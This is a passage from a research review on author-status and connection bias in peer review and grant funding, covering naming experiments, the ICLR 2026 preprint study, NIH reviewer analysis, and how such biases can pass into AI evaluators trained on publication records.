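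$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.83 + 0.80\,q + 0.49\,F + 0.46\,U + 0.74\,C + \dots$$

Here $F$, $U$ and $C$ are 1 if the paper has, respectively, a famous author, an author from a top-50 university, or an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms, such as the author's country, had no significant effect. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score, $p/(1-p)$, by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10.

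Under the formula, a paper of average quality ($q=0$) with none of these advantages has a 14% chance of a positive score. A famous author raises that to 21%, and a top company raises it to 25%, almost as much as one standard deviation of extra quality would. For a paper two standard deviations above average, a famous author raises the chance from 44% to 56%. This increase is larger because the same multiplier on the odds adds more percentage points when the chance is near 50%.

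These estimates may be too high. The scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. By the standard formula for averaging two raters, $2r/(1+r)$, only about 55% of the variation in $q$ is shared between them, and the rest is noise. If famous authors do write better papers, a noisy $q$ misses part of the difference, and the model's estimate of the effect of fame includes that part. Directly comparing the two groups' scores on the same papers would avoid this problem, but bidding would still bias the comparison. WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and those who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and leaned towards those from top universities and companies, so the two groups were not equally matched to the papers they read.

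Okike and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a paper. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) describes how they wrote a fake study of communication during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it, and sent it to reviewers at an orthopaedics journal. 62 reviewers saw prominent authors' names on the paper, including two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and 57 saw no names. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% recommended acceptance with the names and 68% without. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points. The experiment measures the benefit of famous names but can't detect a penalty for unknown ones, because no reviewer saw an unknown author's name. Both groups found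 fewer than one of the five errors on average, so seeing the names made reviewers more lenient but not noticeably more or less careful.

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac and colleagues put 530 conference submissions through both blinded and unblinded review. Here too, reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But they also favoured papers whose first author was a doctoral student, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* The two systems agreed on only 40% of the best papers, partly because of random variation.

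### Experiments that found little

In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen and colleagues found almost no status premium in a preregistered experiment, one whose analysis plan they had fixed in advance. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate one abstract each. Everyone in a field read the same text, but the author's affiliation was a famous American university such as Harvard, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country.

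Across the six fields, the 99% confidence interval for the difference in ratings ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points. These are very small differences on a scale from 4 to 20. Only 2 of the 36 comparisons within fields were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of those two, political scientists were less willing to put the abstract on a conference programme when it came from a famous university, the opposite of a bias towards prestige.

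The sample was also large enough to be informative about yes-or-no choices. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that any plausible effect would multiply the odds of a "yes" by between 0.68 and 1.35. The factor of 1.58 for top universities at WSDM is outside that range.

PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* lists ten randomised trials of hiding names from journal reviewers, and most found no effect. However, several tested whether hiding names improves the quality of reviews, which is a different question from whether it removes an advantage for well-known people. The biggest trial, by Fox and colleagues at *Functional Ecology*, covered 1,432 manuscripts and did find that hiding names reduced the advantage of authors from rich or English-speaking countries. The blog post treats this trial with caution because all three authors edited the journal, no analysis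 plan could be found, and some of the main results counted "rejected, but you may resubmit" as a success.

Nielsen and colleagues used abstracts, varied only the affiliations, and asked survey questions whose answers had no consequences. Most of the other experiments differed from theirs in more than one of these ways.

| Experiment | Material | What varied | Setting | Effect of status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
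| Huber and colleagues | Full paper | Famous, unknown or no name | Real submission | 43 points |
| Okike and colleagues | Full paper | Famous names or none | Real journal, fake paper | 19 points |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Full papers | Names and affiliations, shown or hidden | Real submissions | About 6 to 11 points for an average paper |
| Blank | Full papers | Names and affiliations, shown or hidden | Real submissions | Over 7 points for some middle groups, little at top or bottom |
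| Nielsen and colleagues | Abstracts | Affiliation only | Survey | Close to zero |

The use of abstracts is probably not the main reason for the null result. Ross and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance*, studied 13,000 real abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association's annual meeting. Reviewers saw authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001, but not from 2002 to 2004. According to Nielsen and colleagues, American authors and prestigious American institutions did relatively better when reviewers saw the names, though other things may also have changed between the two periods.

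Fame seems to matter more than affiliation. Tomkins and colleagues collected earlier estimates and found that a famous author multiplied the odds of success by between 1.7 and 5, though the largest figures came from before-and-after comparisons. They had only two estimates for top-50 institutions, 1.02 from Blank's experiment and 1.58 from their own. This may be because reviewers could have read the work of an author like Smith, whereas the name "Harvard" covers thousands of people.

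Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the stakes may also matter. A committee member with ten papers and a deadline has more need of shortcuts than a volunteer who rates a single abstract, and must also worry about backing the wrong papers. No experiment has yet varied only the stakes, so this remains a guess. Still, the experiments with real submissions are the closer match for selection records, because AI evaluators learn from decisions that people made under those conditions.

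### Journals and conferences that changed their rules

When a venue starts hiding authors' names, its records can show who gained and who lost. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, studied a publisher that began to encourage, but not require, authors to remove their names. An earlier version of the paper, *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, explains that IOP Publishing introduced the policy at different times across its physics journals. The team could therefore compare journals that had adopted the policy with those that had not yet adopted it, using 156,015 submissions to 57 journals.

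The policy raised positive reviews by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6% for authors with few citations, and lowered them by 1.8% and 4.6% for moderately cited authors. Highly cited authors also lost a little, but the change was not statistically significant. The policy encouraged but did not require authors to hide their names, and many declined, so these figures probably understate the effect of full anonymity. Only 19% of the most prestigious authors removed their names. An anonymous manuscript under such a policy is therefore a weak sign that the author is not famous, and a model trained on the record could learn to use that sign.

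ICLR went further and made double-blind review compulsory. Sun and colleagues examined 5,027 of its submissions from before and after the switch. *Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly. The team wrote in *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) that the effect was smaller than they had hoped. Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more once the names were hidden, and part of their earlier agreement may have come from reacting to the same name. The blind reviewers also seem to have been better at spotting weak work, since the papers they rejected later received fewer citations than those rejected under the old system.

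The final decision may not contain the same premium as the reviews. At ICLR an area chair, a senior member of the committee, reads the reviews and decides. Chen and colleagues matched borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022 on ratings, topic and other features. They found weak evidence that papers from highly ranked institutions had slightly lower odds of acceptance than their counterparts (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). If the effect is real, area chairs may have been correcting for generous reviews, and a model trained on decisions would learn a smaller premium than one trained on ratings.

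### Ratings at ICLR 2026

ICLR uses double-blind review, but authors may post a paper publicly before review starts, and a reviewer can then find out who wrote it. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared papers whose authors were easy to find this way with papers whose authors were not. They collected over 18,000 reviewed submissions to ICLR 2026 and sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, mostly by a world university ranking. They treated a paper as open if it was on the preprint server arXiv before the review period, and as blind if it appeared there only after the decisions or not at all.

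Reviewers rated papers from 0 to 10. When institutional tier is averaged over a paper's authors, each step up went with 0.050 extra points for blind papers and 0.071 for open ones, or about 0.45 and 0.64 points from the bottom tier to the top. The difference between 0.050 and 0.071 is statistically significant ($p=0.008$), meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if there were no true difference. The evidence is weaker when papers are ranked by their most prestigious author ($p=0.041$), and the difference is not significant when they are ranked by their first author ($p=0.306$).

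Institutional prestige mattered most for borderline papers. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much one more tier of prestige raised a paper's chance of receiving each possible rating. For open papers, with prestige measured by the most prestigious author, the increase was 0.2 percentage points at a rating of 2, 2.5 points at 4.5, and 0.3 points at 7. Prestige made little difference to clear rejects and clear accepts, but ICLR's hardest decisions are about the papers in between.

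Zhao and colleagues treat the extra slope for open papers as an upper bound on the effect of reputation, because authors who post early tend to come from better-ranked institutions, and those at strong institutions may choose to post their best work. The slope could also understate the effect, since many reviewers of an open paper never look for the preprint and some reviewers of a blind paper guess the author anyway. In November 2025, after reviewing had begun, a software bug exposed authors' and reviewers' identities at ICLR and several other conferences. The study uses final ratings, which reviewers could still change after discussion, so a few "blind" ratings may come from people who had seen the names.

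Zhao and colleagues then used AI reviewers so that they could vary the author while keeping the paper the same. They had five models rate each of 600 sampled submissions four times, once with no author and once each with a description of a little-known researcher, a mid-career researcher and a famous one with "over 100,000 citations". All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher ratings as the described author became more prominent. The difference between the least and most prominent author ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points across these four models, and was 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.

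The average size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same set-up. The simulation also can't confirm the human result, because human reviewers may respond differently from these models to a stated reputation. Many other audits of AI reviewers have tested the models' response to reputation with names and affiliations. A stated count of 100,000 citations is a much more obvious cue than a name that a reviewer might not look up.

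### What remains when the names are gone

About 70% of the slope at ICLR (0.050 out of 0.071) was present without a public preprint. Under Zhao and colleagues' framework, this part reflects the content of the papers. That may be largely right, since prestigious institutions can attract able researchers and give them time and equipment, but the data also fit other explanations.

Reviewers sometimes know who the author is even when the name is hidden. In the studies that Snodgrass surveyed, blinding worked for only 53% to 79% of reviews or reviewers. Software can also identify authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that did so from the papers themselves with 40–50% accuracy, and 80% for people with at least 100 earlier publications. The work behind it, by Hill and Provost in 2003, used only the citations. An evaluator that reads a full manuscript with its reference list may therefore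 be less blind to the author's identity than its builders suppose.

The other possibility is the text channel, which is hard to distinguish from quality. Snodgrass describes a small experiment at a paediatrics journal in which Fisher and colleagues sent 57 manuscripts to reviewers with and without the authors' names. Blind reviewers gave better scores to manuscripts whose senior authors had more earlier publications (a correlation of 0.45), but reviewers who saw the names hardly did so (0.14). The team concluded that the blind reviewers had recognized better work, but they may also have been rewarding practised writing.

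Experiments that change only the author's name can't show whether reviewers also give extra credit to prose that sounds like a leading department, because every copy of the manuscript has the same text and would get the same credit. The 43-point advantage for Smith over Inoua, like the smaller figures elsewhere, therefore estimates only the effect of the name. The total advantage in a record of selection decisions could be larger.

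### Choosing records to train on

Builders who have a choice should still prefer double-blind records, because in experiments that find an advantage for well-known authors, hiding names usually shrinks it. Social-science journals use double-blind review more often than natural-science ones, according to a survey that Tomkins and colleagues cite, so the social-science journal records that Gong and colleagues trained on may be somewhat less biased in this way. But double-blind journals normally hide names only from reviewers. Editors see the names, choose the reviewers and make the final decisions. Where a venue has kept its blind reviewers' scores, names had less chance to influence those scores than the final decisions.

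If reviewers disagree more when names are hidden, as they did at ICLR, the labels are noisier and an evaluator trained on them will match held-out labels less often. Someone comparing training sets by accuracy, the usual measure, might then pick the single-blind one. But the premium in single-blind labels is a bigger problem than noise because it doesn't average out.

Builders can also leave out of the training data papers that reviewers could easily have looked up. At ICLR 2026, 38% of the papers with a final decision were on arXiv before review began. Dropping them would remove the steeper of the two slopes, but it would also discard much of the data, including a disproportionate share of the papers from strong institutions. Training only on papers far from the borderline would also reduce the premium, but the training data would then include few of the cases where editors most want help.

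Some journals have switched between showing and hiding authors' names, so their records can be used to compare the two. Laband recounts in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* that the *American Economic Review* hid names from 1973 to 1979, went back to showing them, and adopted double-blind review again after Blank's experiment. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would end double-blind review, partly because online drafts had made anonymity hard to maintain. Researchers could train one evaluator on the years with names and another on the years without, then have both score the same new papers. Economics changed a great deal over those decades, so comparing the years on either side of a single switch would be more convincing than pooling them all.

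## Observational studies of status and connections

The naming experiments hold the paper fixed, so they measure how much a name changes a reviewer's verdict, but not whether the reviewer had good reason to change it. An author's record may give a referee accurate information that the manuscript leaves out, such as how carefully a laboratory collects its data. Observational studies examine this with real decisions, usually by checking how the work fared later.

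### Merton's Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) retells one of his examples. A manuscript by Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics, was once missing his name, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. After learning who had written it, the committee found that the paper had merits after all.

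Rayleigh's standing may have won him credit that the paper did not deserve. Or it may have reflected real ability, which gave the committee a good reason to look again at an odd argument. Merton also described a slower process in which recognition brings money, good students and the confidence to try risky problems, so that the later work really is better. Simply comparing famous authors with unknown ones cannot separate these explanations.

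Merton pointed to a better comparison, which he called the 41st chair. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so some of the people it left out must have been about as good as some of those it let in. If the careers of these two groups then diverge, membership is probably the cause.

### Prizes, grants and baseball

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, looked only at papers that were already in print when their author became more famous. They followed 424 American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honour and comes with a large budget, but it can't improve a paper that is already published. The team tried to match each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The matching paper had to come from the same journal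 and year, with a similar number of authors and nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

Averaged over all the pairs, the appointment made little difference to citations. Papers at least three years old gained nothing. Papers from the year just before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than papers in the comparison group, which averaged 68 in total. The gain for these recent papers was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for novel topics and for winners who had been less eminent beforehand. Readers seem to rely on an author's standing mostly when they have little other information.

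For papers written after the appointment, the team also ran the kind of comparison earlier studies had used. Matching only on the scientists' past success, they found a premium of 10 citations per paper. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that premium, so much of the apparent status effect came from differences between the papers.

The result for recent papers is less certain, because papers published only a few months before the prize have few citations to match on. The selection committee, almost all members of the National Academy of Sciences, may also have spotted papers that were about to succeed anyway. The comparison scientists were prizewinners too, so the estimate is for one more honour near the top of a profession. The gap between a famous author and an unknown one could be much larger.

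*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) came closer to Merton's 41st chair by comparing early-career applicants to the Dutch national research funder whose scores fell just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, although the panels had rated the two groups almost equally. Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped applying for other grants. A model trained on later funding as a measure of merit would therefore underrate people who had been discouraged from applying.

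Both studies have to infer quality, but Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, used a setting where cameras measure it. When a batter in Major League Baseball doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, and cameras record where it actually went. Umpires were more likely to call a strike on a pitch outside the zone when the pitcher had often been an All-Star, and less likely to deny him a strike he had earned. These calls were wrong, although an umpire who is unsure about a close pitch may have some reason to trust an accurate pitcher. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to publishing, because umpires decide in a split second while referees have weeks. But the study shows that experienced judges can give people of high standing credit they haven't earned, even when judging a matter of fact.

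### Names that went missing from emails

Simcoe and Waguespack studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, and an email announces each one to the community. Between 2000 and 2003, the clerks who wrote these emails often replaced some authors' names with "et al.", mostly when proposals piled up before a meeting. Whether a name was left out therefore depended on how busy the clerks were and had little to do with the author's ability.

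For high status, Simcoe and Waguespack used authors who had chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to a journal editor's. They compared the publication rate $P$ when the email showed a chair's name and when it did not, then subtracted the same difference for other authors:

$$(P_{\text{chair, shown}} - P_{\text{chair, hidden}}) - (P_{\text{other, shown}} - P_{\text{other, hidden}})$$

The second difference is there because proposals submitted in the rush before a meeting may be less polished, whoever wrote them.

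In the 2009 draft, names in the email explained up to two thirds of the chairs' advantage in getting published, and Simcoe and Waguespack later raised the figure to three quarters. The exact share is uncertain because only 127 of the 3,719 ordinary proposals had a chair whose name was missing from the email. The effect is still surprisingly large, since anyone who opened the proposal could see all the names on its front page.

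A chair's name probably helped by drawing attention to a proposal. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, so few people could have read them all. Proposals drew more discussion and went through more revisions when the email showed a chair's name. The effect disappeared for proposals that a working group had more or less commissioned, which people were going to read anyway.

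This makes the status premium harder to measure, because it is defined for proposals of equal quality. Comments and revisions improve a document, so the chair's proposal may really be better by the time of the final decision. The final texts used to train a model would contain a real difference in quality, but no evidence that a name in an email had helped produce it.

Simcoe and Waguespack also used a method from the economist Gary Becker to test whether readers were right to favour chairs. If gatekeepers hold a favoured group to a lower standard, that group's barely accepted work should do worse afterwards. Published documents by chairs did not receive fewer citations than others, so Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names carried information about quality.

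But this compares averages, while Becker's argument is about borderline cases. Suppose an editor accepts strangers' papers that score at least 60 and friends' papers that score at least 50. If the accepted papers' scores are spread evenly from 60 to 80 for strangers and from 50 to 100 for friends, the friends' papers average 75 and the strangers' 70, even though the editor held friends to a lower standard.

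### Editors, referees and the people they know

The same problem affects the best-known studies of connections. Laband and Piette (1994), in *Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers*, found that economics articles whose authors had ties to the editor later received more citations than other articles. They concluded that editors mostly use their contacts to find good work. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014), in *Networks and Productivity*, used the fact that editors rotate. While someone was editing a journal, their university colleagues published about twice as many papers in it as at other times. Those papers also received more citations than average.

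The rotation of editors is good evidence that connections affect what a journal publishes, because a department's research is unlikely to double in quality when a colleague becomes an editor and fall back when the colleague's term ends. The citations are weaker evidence that the editors chose well, for the reason just given.

*Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2022) also covered rejected papers, from the *Journal of Human Resources*. Editors were less likely to reject a paper without review if they had once worked with the author or had attended the same doctoral programme, and referees were also more favourable to such authors. There was some evidence that published papers by authors with closer ties to the editor received *fewer* citations, which fits favouritism better. The three studies leave little doubt that connections help authors, but their findings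 conflict on whether the journals gain or lose as a result.

Connections can affect reviews even without friendship. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. Reviewers favoured authors close to them in the co-authorship network, and excluding the reviewers with the closest ties would not have removed the pattern. People close to each other in such a network tend to share methods and assumptions, so some of this favouritism is probably honest agreement about what good science is. That kind of favour could easily reach a name-blind evaluator through the text channel, because methods and assumptions appear in the manuscript.

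### Expertise and bias at the National Institutes of Health

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, by the economist Danielle Li (2013), is the most careful attempt to separate reviewers' expertise from favouritism. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has committees of working scientists score grant applications, then funds them almost strictly in order of score. Li linked 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 to the lists of reviewers who attended each meeting.

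Her argument rests on a difference in shape. Picture a graph with an application's quality along the bottom and its chance of funding up the side. If reviewers favour applicants in their own area, the line for those applicants sits higher at every level of quality. If reviewers understand their own area better, the line is steeper, because good applications gain and weak ones lose. Both can happen together. In simplified form,

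$$P(\text{funded}) = a_0 + a_1 R + a_2\,(R \times Q) + a_3 Q$$

where $Q$ is quality and $R$ is 1 if the applicant's work is related to that of an influential reviewer and 0 otherwise. Li reads $a_1$ as bias and $a_2$ as expertise.

To estimate this, she needed to measure the quality of applications that the NIH had rejected. The grants, called R01s, demand such strong preliminary results that applicants often publish the work even if they aren't funded. Li searched for articles by the same applicant with similar wording in the title or abstract and counted the citations they eventually received. She included only articles published within a year of the meeting, because a grant could hardly have paid for research that appeared so soon. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, which exist because the NIH's institutes have separate budgets. Their measured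 quality was about the same, so funding itself does not seem to have inflated it.

Li also needed a measure of relatedness that was distinct from quality. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years, but good scientists attract more citations from everyone. So she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, and looked at how many of those reviewers were permanent members of the committee. Permanent members serve four-year terms and typically prepare the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members prepare one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. A citation from a permanent member should therefore connect an applicant to a more influential reviewer without indicating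 better work.

The advantage shrank a great deal as she added these controls:

| Comparison | Extra chance of funding per related permanent member |
|---|---|
| Applicants at the same meeting | 3.3 points |
| Same, with similar publications, grants and background | 1.5 points |
| Same, and related to equally many reviewers in total | 0.7 points |
| Part of this that Li attributes to bias | 0.5 points |

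Only about a fifth of applications succeeded, and the committees did not respond strongly to quality, so a bias of half a percentage point was not negligible. It had the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, or roughly 75 later citations. A second method compared the same applicant at meetings with different numbers of related reviewers and estimated the bias at 0.7 percentage points per related reviewer.

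Expertise also had a clear effect. Every 100 citations of extra quality raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points for an applicant related to one temporary member, and by 1.09 points for an applicant related to one permanent member. On these estimates, replacing the temporary member with a permanent one adds 0.5 points for an application whose research later receives no citations, and about 1.8 points for one whose research receives 300.

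One might object that reviewers were backing valuable work that citations miss. Li replies that citations would then predict funding less well for related applicants, but they predicted it better. The objection still has some force, because reviewers could be good at recognising citable work in their own area and also have sound reasons for wanting more of it.

Li measures shared subject matter. NIH rules bar co-authors, advisers and close colleagues from taking part in a decision, so her results provide little evidence about friends. Working on similar subjects does not always help an applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers gave harsher scores to proposals closer to their own work. Specialists may see more flaws and be more forgiving when they know who the applicant is, but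 neither study tests this.

To test whether the NIH would have done better to ignore these relationships, Li re-ranked the applications as if no applicant had been related to a permanent member. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the newly funded set of projects produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), is a little more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

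An application's committee could matter more than any of this. In a typical committee, one standard deviation of extra quality raised the chance of funding by about 6%, and in the better ones by 13% or more. In the worst quarter to third of committees, higher quality was associated with a lower chance of funding. Some of these committees may have been prioritizing something else, such as new investigators. A builder who pools the decisions of all 250 committees would also be training the AI evaluator on decisions from the worst ones.

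### Soft information in a training record

The NIH results show that reviewers can have soft information, or at least understand some applications far better than others do. As a result, Li points out, a gap between connected and unconnected applicants of equal quality can appear even when nobody is biased.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of proposals are good and a committee funds a proposal only if it is more likely to be good than not. A reviewer who knows the applicant's work judges correctly 90% of the time, and a reviewer from another field does so 60% of the time.

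| Reviewer | Favourable reports | Chance that a proposal with a favourable report is good | Decision on favourable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the applicant's work | 34% of proposals | 79% | Fund |
| From another field | 46% of proposals | 39% | Reject |

The committee funds 90% of the good proposals from connected applicants and none of the good proposals from anyone else. That is a premium of 90 percentage points by the definition used so far, even though the committee judged every report on its merits.

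If a name-blind evaluator is trained on these decisions, and the text reveals who is connected but not which proposals are good, the evaluator that fits the record best gives every connected-looking proposal a 34% chance of selection and every other proposal no chance. The reviewers used soft information harmlessly, to prefer particular connected applicants whose proposals they knew were good. The evaluator lacks that information and learns to prefer connected applicants in general, although good proposals are equally common in both groups.

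Removing every trace of connections from the data can discard evidence of quality, though it discards less if the evaluator can see the applicant's publications. Li attributes only a small part of the raw advantage of related applicants at the NIH to bias, and much of the rest arose because reviewers tend to cite good scientists. Leaving out all the decisions in which a reviewer was close to the applicant would lose more. Those decisions contain the bias, but they also followed quality more closely than the others, so they are some of the most informative labels in the record.

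Ideally, a selection process would use reviewers' information without their bias. Li says in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that asking reviewers for "all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest" is a much harder problem. Her re-ranking removed both the information and the bias, so the loss of 2% to 3% does not measure the effect of removing the bias alone.

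A builder, unlike a committee, can tell the model during training which decisions involved a close reviewer, then score all new applications as if none did. This removes the $a_1$ term in Li's equation from the scores, while the model still learns from the better-informed labels. It also makes the model less likely to learn to use signs of connection in the text. The method can't supply the reviewer's private knowledge, and it requires a record of who reviewed what. The NIH kept attendance lists but destroyed the individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, and a journal's back issues usually don't name the referees.

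Some harm from favouritism would remain even if an evaluator judged quality perfectly. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Their applications would then be weaker, and the evaluator would score them lower.

### Why citations are not a clean label

Some builders train evaluators on citations, which come from thousands of readers instead of two or three referees. Citations may still reflect an author's status, because those readers know who wrote the paper and may also be more likely to come across it if the author is well known.

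The text of the papers that gained 24 citations after a Howard Hughes appointment had not changed, but a model trained on citation counts would treat those extra citations as evidence that the text was better. The bias should be worst for work whose quality readers are least sure of, which is also where an evaluator would be most useful.

Citations can share the gatekeepers' bias, so they are a poor check on it. Li acknowledges that this would lead her to underestimate bias, although comparing permanent and temporary members reduces the problem by holding an applicant's general reputation roughly constant. The problem also affects her later study with Leila Agha of 130,000 funded NIH grants, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents for students. A panel could appear to predict citations by rewarding the rank of an applicant's institution, without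 reading the proposal. An AI evaluator could do the same, which is one reason a 2026 decomposition of economics publishing tries to measure merit from the text instead.

Citations from outside a community are probably less biased by status than citations from within it. At the IETF, documents by working-group chairs received more citations than other documents from later IETF documents, but no more from patents or academic articles. People inside a community may cite a senior figure out of respect or to please someone who will judge their own work, while an engineer drafting a patent elsewhere has little reason to care who chaired a committee. The chairs could also have deserved the extra citations from insiders, if they worked on problems that mattered mainly within the IETF. Training an AI evaluator on outside citations should still reduce the effect of status on its labels, but it would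 favour work with uses elsewhere, so a good paper on a question that only specialists care about would score badly.

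## Experiments that train models on publication outcomes

Several teams have trained evaluators on publication outcomes, using journal tiers, conference verdicts or citation counts as labels. These evaluators never see an author's name or affiliation, so status can affect their scores only through the text. Most of the results measure how often an evaluator matches the record. As the example of evaluators A and B showed, that rate cannot be used to separate quality from status, but some of the experiments include further tests that provide some evidence of what the models learned.

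### Journal tiers in eight fields

For each of eight social sciences, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly small language models on pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published the article. They tested the models on pitches from articles published after 30 June 2025, using 120 pitches for management and 200 for every other field. The last column of the table gives the best score by a model not trained on the tiers.

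| Field | Training pitches | Journals per tier, top to bottom | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 4, 4, 9, 13 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 5, 18, 7, 8 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 5, 10, 10, 8 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 4, 11, 20, 10 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 6, 3, 5, 5 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 4, 9, 18, 9 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
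| Business and finance | 4,550 | 3, 8, 10, 14 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 3, 5, 7, 11 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Guessing would score 25%. Because the test sets are small, each score could be off by about 5 to 9 points either way, depending on the field. Picking the best of three models on the test set also slightly inflates the trained models' scores. The gaps are much too large for either problem to explain, so a 150-word pitch clearly contains information about the journal's tier.

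Some of the pitches reveal methods or results, contrary to the description in the study's main text. The extraction prompt calls for the methodological approach, and the pitch about gamers' CVs describes the whole experimental design. That pitch also ends by mentioning "actual hiring biases", which gives away the finding. Another pitch describes a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. Such a survey takes money and access to arrange, so a pitch can contain signs of its author's resources.

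### Editors against the answer key

In management, Gong and colleagues compared the models with people. The 48 editors and board members individually matched the journal's tier on 36.2% of their ratings, and their majority vote matched it on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that had a clear winner. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well, at 40.8% of 103 pitches. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, while the best trained model reached 59.2%.

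The study counts an expert as wrong whenever the expert disagrees with the journal. If three editors had placed the gaming pitch in the second tier, the study would have counted three errors, even if the editors had noticed merit that the journals missed. Nobody knows how often experts noticed such merit, because the data contain no other measure of quality. The survey also asked the experts to rate the quality of the idea, while the model was trained on 4,479 pitches labeled with their tiers. Its lead of 17.6 points over the experts' vote shows that it predicts the tiers better, which is a different skill from judging the quality of research.

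The experts' ratings contained some signal. The experts agreed moderately on which ideas were better than others, but drew the lines between tiers in different places. They were also often right where the models were wrong. On the 89 pitches with a clear vote, the experts, a pair of trained models, or both matched the journal's tier 77.5% of the time, well above the rate for either alone.

### Why a low score before training proves little

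Gong and colleagues argue that their trained models cannot be relying on surface cues such as topic and wording, because the same models scored close to 25% before training. They reason that if such cues were enough, the untrained models would already have used them.

But an untrained model doesn't know which cues go with which tier. Someone who has never seen the list of psychology journals can't know that a study of happiness probably belongs in the third tier, but could learn this from a few dozen labelled examples. Fine-tuning provides such examples. We should therefore expect a low score before training and a high one afterwards whether the model learned surface cues or a field's standards.

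The untrained models could also distinguish stronger pitches from weaker ones better than their scores suggest. In a second test, models had to pick which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% afterwards, which means it had about three quarters of its final margin over guessing before training. In the four-way test, the untrained models mostly seem to have had trouble placing the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven general-purpose models never rated a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier.

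### A journal's subject in place of its standards

The test pitches come from the same journals as the training pitches, and each tier contains only a few journals, so a model could score well by learning what each journal publishes.

A model could sort psychology pitches by topic and type of article without judging whether any of the ideas is good. Two of the four journals in the top tier, *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, publish mostly reviews of earlier research. The second tier includes *Psychological Methods* and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. The third includes journals of happiness, positive psychology, ageing and aggression, and the fourth includes journals of religion, ecopsychology, and reproduction and infancy. A pitch that sums up decades of research is therefore likely to be rated exceptional, one about a statistical method strong, one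 about happiness fair, and one about prayer limited.

This may explain much of psychology's 85.5% score, the highest of the eight fields. Gong and colleagues suggest instead that psychology is easier because its articles follow stricter conventions, such as structured abstracts and explicit hypotheses. But rewriting every article as a one-paragraph pitch should remove most of those conventions. The researchers did flag the review journals as unusual and set them aside for separate checks.

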